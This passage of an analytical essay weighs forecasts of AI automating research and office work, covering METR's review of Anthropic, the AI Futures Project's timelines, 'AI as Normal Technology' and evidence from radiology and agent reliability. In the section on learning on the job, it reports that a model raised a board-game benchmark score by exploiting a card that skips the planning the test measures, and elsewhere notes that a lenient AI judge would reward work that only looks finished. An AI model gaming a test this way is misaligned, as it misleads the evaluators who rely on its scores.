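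|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These August forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. The three forecasters agree fairly closely on the earliest plausible date, but Lifland gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder will take more than 44 years to arrive.

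### How AI 2027 has held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. It estimated that events had moved about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and that at that pace the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. By August, its estimate of the pace had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's.

A critic on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. The group's own figures showed that AI's speedup of programming, the measure closest to the argument, was only 17% of what the group had predicted. Revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, and one of the forecasters replied that it had since passed that level.

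The reply is relevant to the economic part of the scenario but doesn't show that the prediction about programming speed was right. If AI companies earn the predicted revenue while AI speeds up their research less than predicted, AI is a successful product, but the feedback loop that is supposed to extend its abilities from programming to all other office work is weaker than the scenario assumed. So the grading supported the group's general picture of fast progress more than its dates for superhuman AI. By autumn, there was better evidence about research speed.

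### Measuring AI's part in AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

Extending these figures by 25 percentage points every six months gives 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve through 1% and 26% gives 92% by February 2027. Neither projection shows when Claude could work unsupervised, because the last few percent may include the decisions that everything else depends on.

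The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and both companies have a commercial interest in appearing close to automated research.

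Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a later, outside review of Anthropic's records. METR spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews with staff, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'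 are.

Public models alone show much less acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's own index has risen at a nearly steady pace since 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Outsiders can't test these models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

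Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other companies go faster. According to his summary of METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

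METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not started scaling its training compute faster, but it thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. Much of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, and METR saw only some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive on average, based on informal polls and interviews. Workers could be 12 times as productive while the pace of progress only doubles if research also depends on things AI can't speed up as easily, such as computing for experiments. The staff may also be exaggerating. Either way, employees' estimates of their own productivity are a poor guide to how fast models improve.

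### The November update

METR's report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than anything else had that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That increase of 0.7 matches METR's figures, since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7. The group was surprised that its August model had forecast too slow a pace. Even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest, gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would be this large by November.

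All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. LEAP's experts gave much later dates in the spring.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
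| Extending recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. In the group's model, it is the main skill AI still has to learn after programming. It is also hard to measure, because it can take months to find out whether a research idea is good.

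Several of the dates in the table depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were really 1.3 times its old rate. If that is the true rate and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only 1.24 times. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the report that moved the forecast to 2027 is also compatible with little unexpected having happened.

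Even people who expect very rapid progress disagree about the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks anyone who took the companies' earlier statements seriously should have changed their forecast months before.

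### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A one-time doubling of the pace would bring AI's next achievements forward without making progress explosive. The November dates probably hold only if better models keep speeding up research by enough to outweigh any increase in its difficulty.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI initially makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and this multiplier rises by 0.5 after each advance that would have taken a year at the old pace. The first such advance takes 7.1 months, the second 5.5 and the third 4.4. But if each also needs 30% more research than the last, beyond what growing budgets already cover, they take 7.1, 7.1 and 7.5 months. Progress is then still much faster than it used to be, but it no longer accelerates.

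METR found no sign of strong diminishing returns, and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress over the next 12 months. That supports the faster case. But METR was not confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outside researchers can't check whether METR missed something.

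Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a more basic doubt in his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* By his reading, performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while benchmark scores rose. METR's report partly addresses this doubt, because it uses internal data he didn't have and finds faster progress. But it still relies mainly on benchmark scores, and its conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks". Both findings would be consistent with models improving quickly at clearly defined problems and slowly at deciding which problems are worth solving.

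More code does not necessarily mean more research, either. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from the growth in Anthropic's code how much faster its researchers work. One reader of his analysis pointed out that if half of the work had been something other than coding and could not be sped up, useful code output could at most double. Another reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Demirer and colleagues found the same limit between writing code and releasing software.

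As with software releases, the bottleneck would disappear once AI could do the part of the work that still requires humans. Here the missing skill is research taste, and the November update is about AI acquiring it. The objection is therefore about when AI will learn this skill, for which there is far less data than for programming.

### From programming to other office work

AI research is one specialized kind of knowledge work, so a company whose AI outperformed all its researchers would still have to produce systems that outperform accountants, lawyers and editors. The AI Futures Project expects those systems to follow quickly, because superhuman AI researchers could find better ways to train AI for everything else.

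Programming may be an unusually easy kind of knowledge work for AI to start with. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that models' 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. The author had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to half as long as on METR's suite.

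Together these estimates imply that, within a single profession, AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on work that a computer can easily check than on the work people actually do. If both horizons doubled every four months, ordinary work would trail by only about two years. But the gap between easily checked tasks and METR's suite was much larger than expected, so the two horizons may not be growing at the same rate.

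Companies have a strong incentive to close the gap. People in the 44 occupations that GDPval covers earn about $3 trillion a year, so a company that charged even 2% of that for AI to do their work would earn $60 billion a year. As the gains from automating programming shrink, law, finance and administration should become more attractive to automate.

But a company training a model needs a way to judge its work. It can run tests on a program, but for an architect's drawings it has to pay professionals or rely on an AI judge, which can make mistakes that training makes worse. For example, training a model against the Remote Labor Index's AI judge, which is too generous, would reward work that only looks finished.

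Better judges may solve this, and superhuman AI researchers could presumably help build them. But some of the necessary information exists only in workplaces, such as why a particular client rejected a report that looked fine. Even a superhuman AI researcher can't deduce all of it from inside a laboratory. A long delay between automated research and automated office work is therefore plausible, though there is no good way yet to estimate its length.

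### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks that current systems can't do at all, so a forecast based on what they do now will be far too low. This is another argument for expecting large changes, and it doesn't depend on extending a current trend.

His evidence is a series of failed predictions. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne expected computers to be good at tasks for which a programmer could write out the rules. Neural networks then learned tasks for which no one had written rules. Later writers described AI as cheap prediction, shortly before models began producing essays, pictures and programs. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming, mathematics and reading comprehension.

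Erdil applies the same criticism to a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu assumes that language models can affect about 20% of US work, measured by wages, and that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. The cost of that work would fall by about 15%, which is equivalent to a 17.6% rise in productivity. Multiplying 17.6% by 4.6% gives an overall gain of about 0.8% over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models. But the 20% is researchers' judgment of what AI could do when they made the estimate, and the calculation keeps it fixed.

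The Remote Labor Index has since given his argument some support. A straight line through its first two record scores, 2.5% and 4.17%, would have reached 100% in about 20 years, but the record was above 40% by November 2026. Even allowing for the improved test setup, models improved much faster than the line implied.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a system with limited resources can do all this work. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or about 10^24 over 30 years of learning, and the largest AI training runs already exceed that. AI still lacks an algorithm that learns as well as the brain does. Evolution produced one, and physical limits imply that the process took less than the equivalent of 10^45 calculations.

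He assumes the discovery is equally likely to come at any power of ten between the computing used so far and that limit. If the total so far is 10^30, 15 powers of ten remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of them, so the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% in case his model is wrong, then says the true chance is significantly higher because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

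The 20% figure deserves little confidence, because nobody knows whether the discovery is equally likely at each step, and a starting total of 10^26 would lower the figure to 16%. Erdil's criticism of forecasts based on present abilities is much more convincing than his predicted date. It gives a good reason not to assume that office jobs will be protected for decades by the parts AI does badly today, but it doesn't show that AI will learn those parts by 2027.

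## AI as Normal Technology, radiology and the argument against

People doubt the AI Futures Project's forecasts for different reasons. Some think AI is still far from outperforming people at most knowledge work. Others think the threshold is too poorly defined to forecast. Still others accept that AI may cross it soon, but expect jobs and the economy to change slowly as a result. Evidence for one of these views is often useless for another. For example, we can't judge how good electric motors were from the decades factories took to make good use of them.

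In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mostly argue that the threshold is ill-defined and less consequential than it sounds. The word "normal" is misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. In his 2026 conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor weren't AI skeptics.

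### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into four steps. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through the economy, which may require new training, workplace rules and laws. A better model speeds up invention, but the other steps also depend on how fast people and organizations change.

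Many people can adopt a product without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. "AI as Normal Technology," published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts the resulting rise in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the hours in which people used it.

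Electricity had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and organized workers. AI doesn't need a new building, so it could spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that software can reach everybody in a day, but people still take time to change their habits. Their reply is more convincing for existing firms than for new ones, which can organize themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower competitors.

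Where mistakes are dangerous, testing slows adoption further. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the researcher Ajeya Cotra restates the problem for AI that has to learn from real use. Developers have to wait for it to fail in ways it can learn from, and customers may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

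All this is good evidence that large economic effects could take decades, but weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do. Even the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035.

### Why they reject AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no event would show that AGI existed as clearly as an explosion shows that an atomic bomb works. They added that the bomb's effects are immediate, whereas businesses and governments would have no particular reason to act on the day a company declared that it had built AGI.

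"AI as Normal Technology" objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It argues that this definition describes the state of the world, not a property of an AI system. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job unless society lets it run large experiments on people. The paper therefore calls it a category error to use laboratory tests to judge whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs.

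That is right about medical research but too strong for much remote work. A freelancer's client often sees only messages and finished files, and the Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI can produce files that a client would accept. It doesn't test the messages, which also matter, but researchers can still measure a large part of an AI's ability to do this work before anyone adopts it.

They also object that the comparison with humans keeps changing, since people turn to new tasks once AI makes the old ones cheap. Fixing the list of tasks in a given year makes the threshold measurable, but it doesn't weaken their point about consequences. An AI that outperformed people at every task on the 2025 list wouldn't necessarily leave people without work in 2035.

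### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is hard to disprove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reduce it to the idea that a long causal chain lies between better AI and its effects on society, which gives people many chances to shape those effects. They admit that many readers find this almost tautological. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict the claim, because their argument that effects will be slow is compatible with methods improving at any speed.

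Recursive self-improvement is the main thing that could make Narayanan revise the framework. In his 2026 talk, he said the framework held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of this kind. He also argued that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, so even clear evidence of self-improvement might not change his view of jobs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will look for early warnings of faster AI progress. They plan to repeatedly give AI agents long, messy research problems, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In the first trials, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. If reviewers start to accept such papers, that would be evidence against one of the main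 reasons for expecting slow progress.

The 2025 essay also made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Getting someone to give a small bonus to charity wouldn't count against the second prediction, because people often donate willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much allowance to make for ordinary human failings such as impatience, so people would probably disagree about whether a narrow win for AI refuted either prediction.

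### Ten steps at 95%

If every step of a job has to succeed, a small failure rate at each step adds up. An AI that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The table shows how quickly the success rate falls as jobs get longer.

| Reliability per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
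| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the AI corrects 80% of its errors as it goes, its reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes 90% of ten-step jobs.

The economist Michael Kremer published a theory of such production in 1993, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his theory, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so one bad step can ruin the rest of the work. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* applies the idea to jobs, with the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

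*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the theory to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some of her tasks, she can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Her remaining work also becomes more valuable. Suppose a perfect piece of work is worth $1,000, and AI does nine of its ten steps at 90% quality. Those nine steps together preserve 39% of the value, so a person who improves the last step from 90% to 99% adds about $35. If AI does its nine steps at 99% quality, the same improvement adds about $82.

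Income from work can therefore rise while AI takes over most of a job. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, measures of "exposure" to AI overstate how many workers AI will displace, because they add up the risk to each task separately. This problem affects the Stanford study of young workers less, because that study uses exposure only to sort occupations into groups.

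### How bottlenecks give way

The same arithmetic gives companies a reason to automate the last step. If a person's contribution to it is worth $82 instead of $35, a machine that can make that contribution is worth more too. Once AI can do every step, there is no human bottleneck to raise pay, so workers could do well for years and then lose out quickly.

AI's rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it has already overcome some earlier bottlenecks. This supports Erdil's warning against forecasts based on what AI can do today, though it doesn't prove that AI will overcome the next bottleneck.

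Employers may also stop using people for a step of the work before AI is better at it. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as one chain. Suppose AI is better at steps one to four and six to ten, and a person is slightly better at step five. To use the person, the firm has to hand the work to her and then back to AI. If those handovers cost more than her better work is worth, the firm will have AI do all ten steps.

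AI can also change jobs without automating anything. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that firms may divide tasks among workers differently if AI merely reduces the information lost when work passes between them. Rules that protect a bundle of tasks can preserve a senior job while eliminating the junior role that covered the automated tasks.

These models support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual change less than they first seem to. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can jump even if AI improves smoothly. Bottlenecks explain why AI can do most tasks well while few people lose their jobs, but they don't imply that people will keep doing the remaining tasks for long.

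### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

AI soon did well at reading images. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2017) tested a neural network and four radiologists on 420 chest X-rays. The network outscored the radiologists, 0.435 to an average of 0.387, on a measure that penalizes both missed pneumonia and false alarms. But neither the network nor the radiologists saw the patients' histories, which doctors normally use.

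AI has also helped in real clinics. A Swedish breast screening trial of more than 80,000 women, reported by Lång and colleagues in 2023, used AI to help decide which scans needed a second reader and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists using AI found about six cancers per 1,000 women, compared with five under the usual system, and did 44% fewer readings.

Yet demand for radiologists grew. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (*Works in Progress*, 2025) that American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

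Mousa gives several reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. AI models often do worse in a new hospital than in tests, and many look for only a few conditions. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept scans that no doctor has read. Radiologists also spent only about 36% of their working time reading images in one study. If AI did all the reading, hospitals would need 36% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but a 56% rise in scans would restore all of those jobs. Limits on training places also help to keep pay high, whatever AI can do.

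Hinton's forecast was therefore wrong about jobs and too early about ability. He told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiology is a good example of how AI can do impressively well on one task and still be far from doing the whole job.

Radiology is a much weaker guide to general AI systems. The programs that hospitals bought could not read a patient's history, question a colleague or learn a new kind of scan from instructions, but a general system might eventually do all three. In 2025 general models were still bad at difficult scans. *Radiology's Last Exam*, by Datta and colleagues, found that GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 30% of 50 hard cases, compared with 83% for radiologists, though newer models may do much better. Most office workers also lack the protection of a medical license, since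 a company doesn't need permission to have AI edit a report.

Radiology is also a selective example, because people cite it for the very reason that the forecast failed. "AI as Normal Technology", the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, acknowledges substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, considers call centers a better early test than radiology because their work consists of short, similar and entirely digital tasks.

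### Learning on the job

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said he expected AGI to take about a decade, mainly because agents lacked basic abilities such as continual learning. A new employee who hears that a client dislikes pie charts will remember it next month, but an AI model's training ends before its customers start using it. AI as Normal Technology points out that if a model works out how to use an unfamiliar software library with one user's help, the next user has to give it the same help again.

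Developers can work around this by letting a model keep notes. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests how much notes help a model play a board game. The game is obscure enough that models have probably not memorized good strategies. Each model plays ten times and can keep notes between games. Its score is the better of its last two games, out of 21 possible objectives. To measure learning, Epoch AI also gives the model only two games, tells it to score as highly as possible right away, and subtracts that result from the ten-game score.

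In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported little evidence that models learned from experience. The models' gains from practice were close to zero or negative, and an audit found that their notes contained unresolved contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

By the autumn, frontier models had passed the median of the 13 people who completed Epoch AI's human trial, and occasionally matched the best. Much of this improvement has an explanation other than better learning. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply once it began exploiting one powerful card, which lets a player avoid much of the planning the test is meant to measure. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card and replaced Astra's published score with one from a run without it.

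The direct measurements show that models also got better at learning. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models were gaining two or three. A model that finished with 12 objectives after gaining three would have scored nine without practice, so most of its score would still come from its starting level. Epoch AI does not report Astra's learning gain separately, so it is unknown how much of its lead over the median player came from practice.

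The test setup can affect a model's score as much as learning does. Changing when a model had to condense its memory moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's by 12, which is equivalent to between two and three objectives. The comparison with people is also rough. Epoch AI measures human learning as the improvement from a person's first two games to their last two, and people may not have tried as hard to score in games that didn't count.

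So models can now learn some things from practice, at least within one long session. Remembering a client's preferences for years is a harder problem, and a board game with fixed rules is weak evidence about it. But if notes turn out to be enough, AI has an advantage over people, because a company can copy one agent's notes to a thousand others.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An employer also needs to know whether an AI that did a task correctly today will do it correctly tomorrow. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it has only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

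Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models did 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, caused some tools to fail, and asked the models how confident they were in their answers. They found that accuracy had risen a great deal but reliability had improved only slightly. Models that could do a task often failed to do it every time, and many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

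The trend is flat partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues define reliability, which they deliberately separate from accuracy. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)².

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

A model that always fails is perfectly consistent. If a later model succeeds four times in five, it is far more useful, but its consistency falls to 0.36. This may help explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones on consistency.

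Consistency of results makes up only a ninth of the overall reliability score. Another two ninths measure how well models cope with failing tools and changed data formats, and models already score near the maximum on both. The overall score can therefore stay fairly flat while the parts an employer cares about most improve. Recent models got better at judging how likely they were to succeed and broke fewer rules, though they still made mistakes with charges and refunds.

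Nobody asked people to do the same tasks five times, so the study can't show whether AI is less reliable than they are. It does support the narrower conclusion that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a good assistant and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. In Karpathy's experience working on self-driving cars at Tesla, each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. If that holds for office work, impressive demonstrations could come years before AI that needs no supervision.

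### Tacit knowledge and personal relationships

Much of the knowledge in an organization is not written down, such as which supplier always delivers late and which figures the director will question. "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that AI will have to learn such things separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organization, partly because companies may not want to share sensitive data with AI developers.

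This is one of the better reasons to expect a delay between AI doing well on tests and AI outperforming experienced staff. But some of this knowledge is reflected in written records. The Platformer writer's agent, which could draw on years of articles and edits, was much better at writing columns than at editing them. Access to records may therefore help more with producing work than with judging it, though one newsletter is too little evidence to establish this.

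Relational work is different because people may prefer a human even when a machine would do the work equally well. A client may want a human financial adviser because she trusts him, and a patient may want to hear bad news from a person. Such preferences can preserve jobs, so they are evidence that crossing the threshold would have smaller consequences. They are evidence about ability only if the relationship improves the work itself, for example because clients tell a person things they wouldn't tell a machine.

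Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Companies need this work today, but a sufficiently reliable AI would need less supervision, so their prediction depends on AI's failures remaining common or serious.

### Skeptical claims that events have overtaken

In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor have moved away from the view that agents lose their way on long tasks, which was still reasonable in 2025. In May 2026 they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records needed to check the claim. They still accepted that there was mounting evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

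The 2025 essay also described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest. That description still fits the rise in finished releases, but no longer fits the larger rise in the amount of code developers produce. AI can now do more than assist with paid projects, since it completes a substantial minority of those in the Remote Labor Index unaided.

Claims about open-ended work have held up better. Reviewers rejected the agents' research papers, and Epoch AI's staff would not have accepted the newest models' work from a colleague. Both trials were small, and new models could quickly change the results. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, so they now disagree with the AI Futures Project more about what will happen after AI improves than about whether it will improve.

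Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's writing still goes further than this position allows. In *At a glance*, they list their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Slow adoption and remaining bottlenecks can explain why AI hasn't replaced engineers, but the claim that it won't also requires that people keep some part of the job that AI never learns to do well enough, or that employers never let it do.
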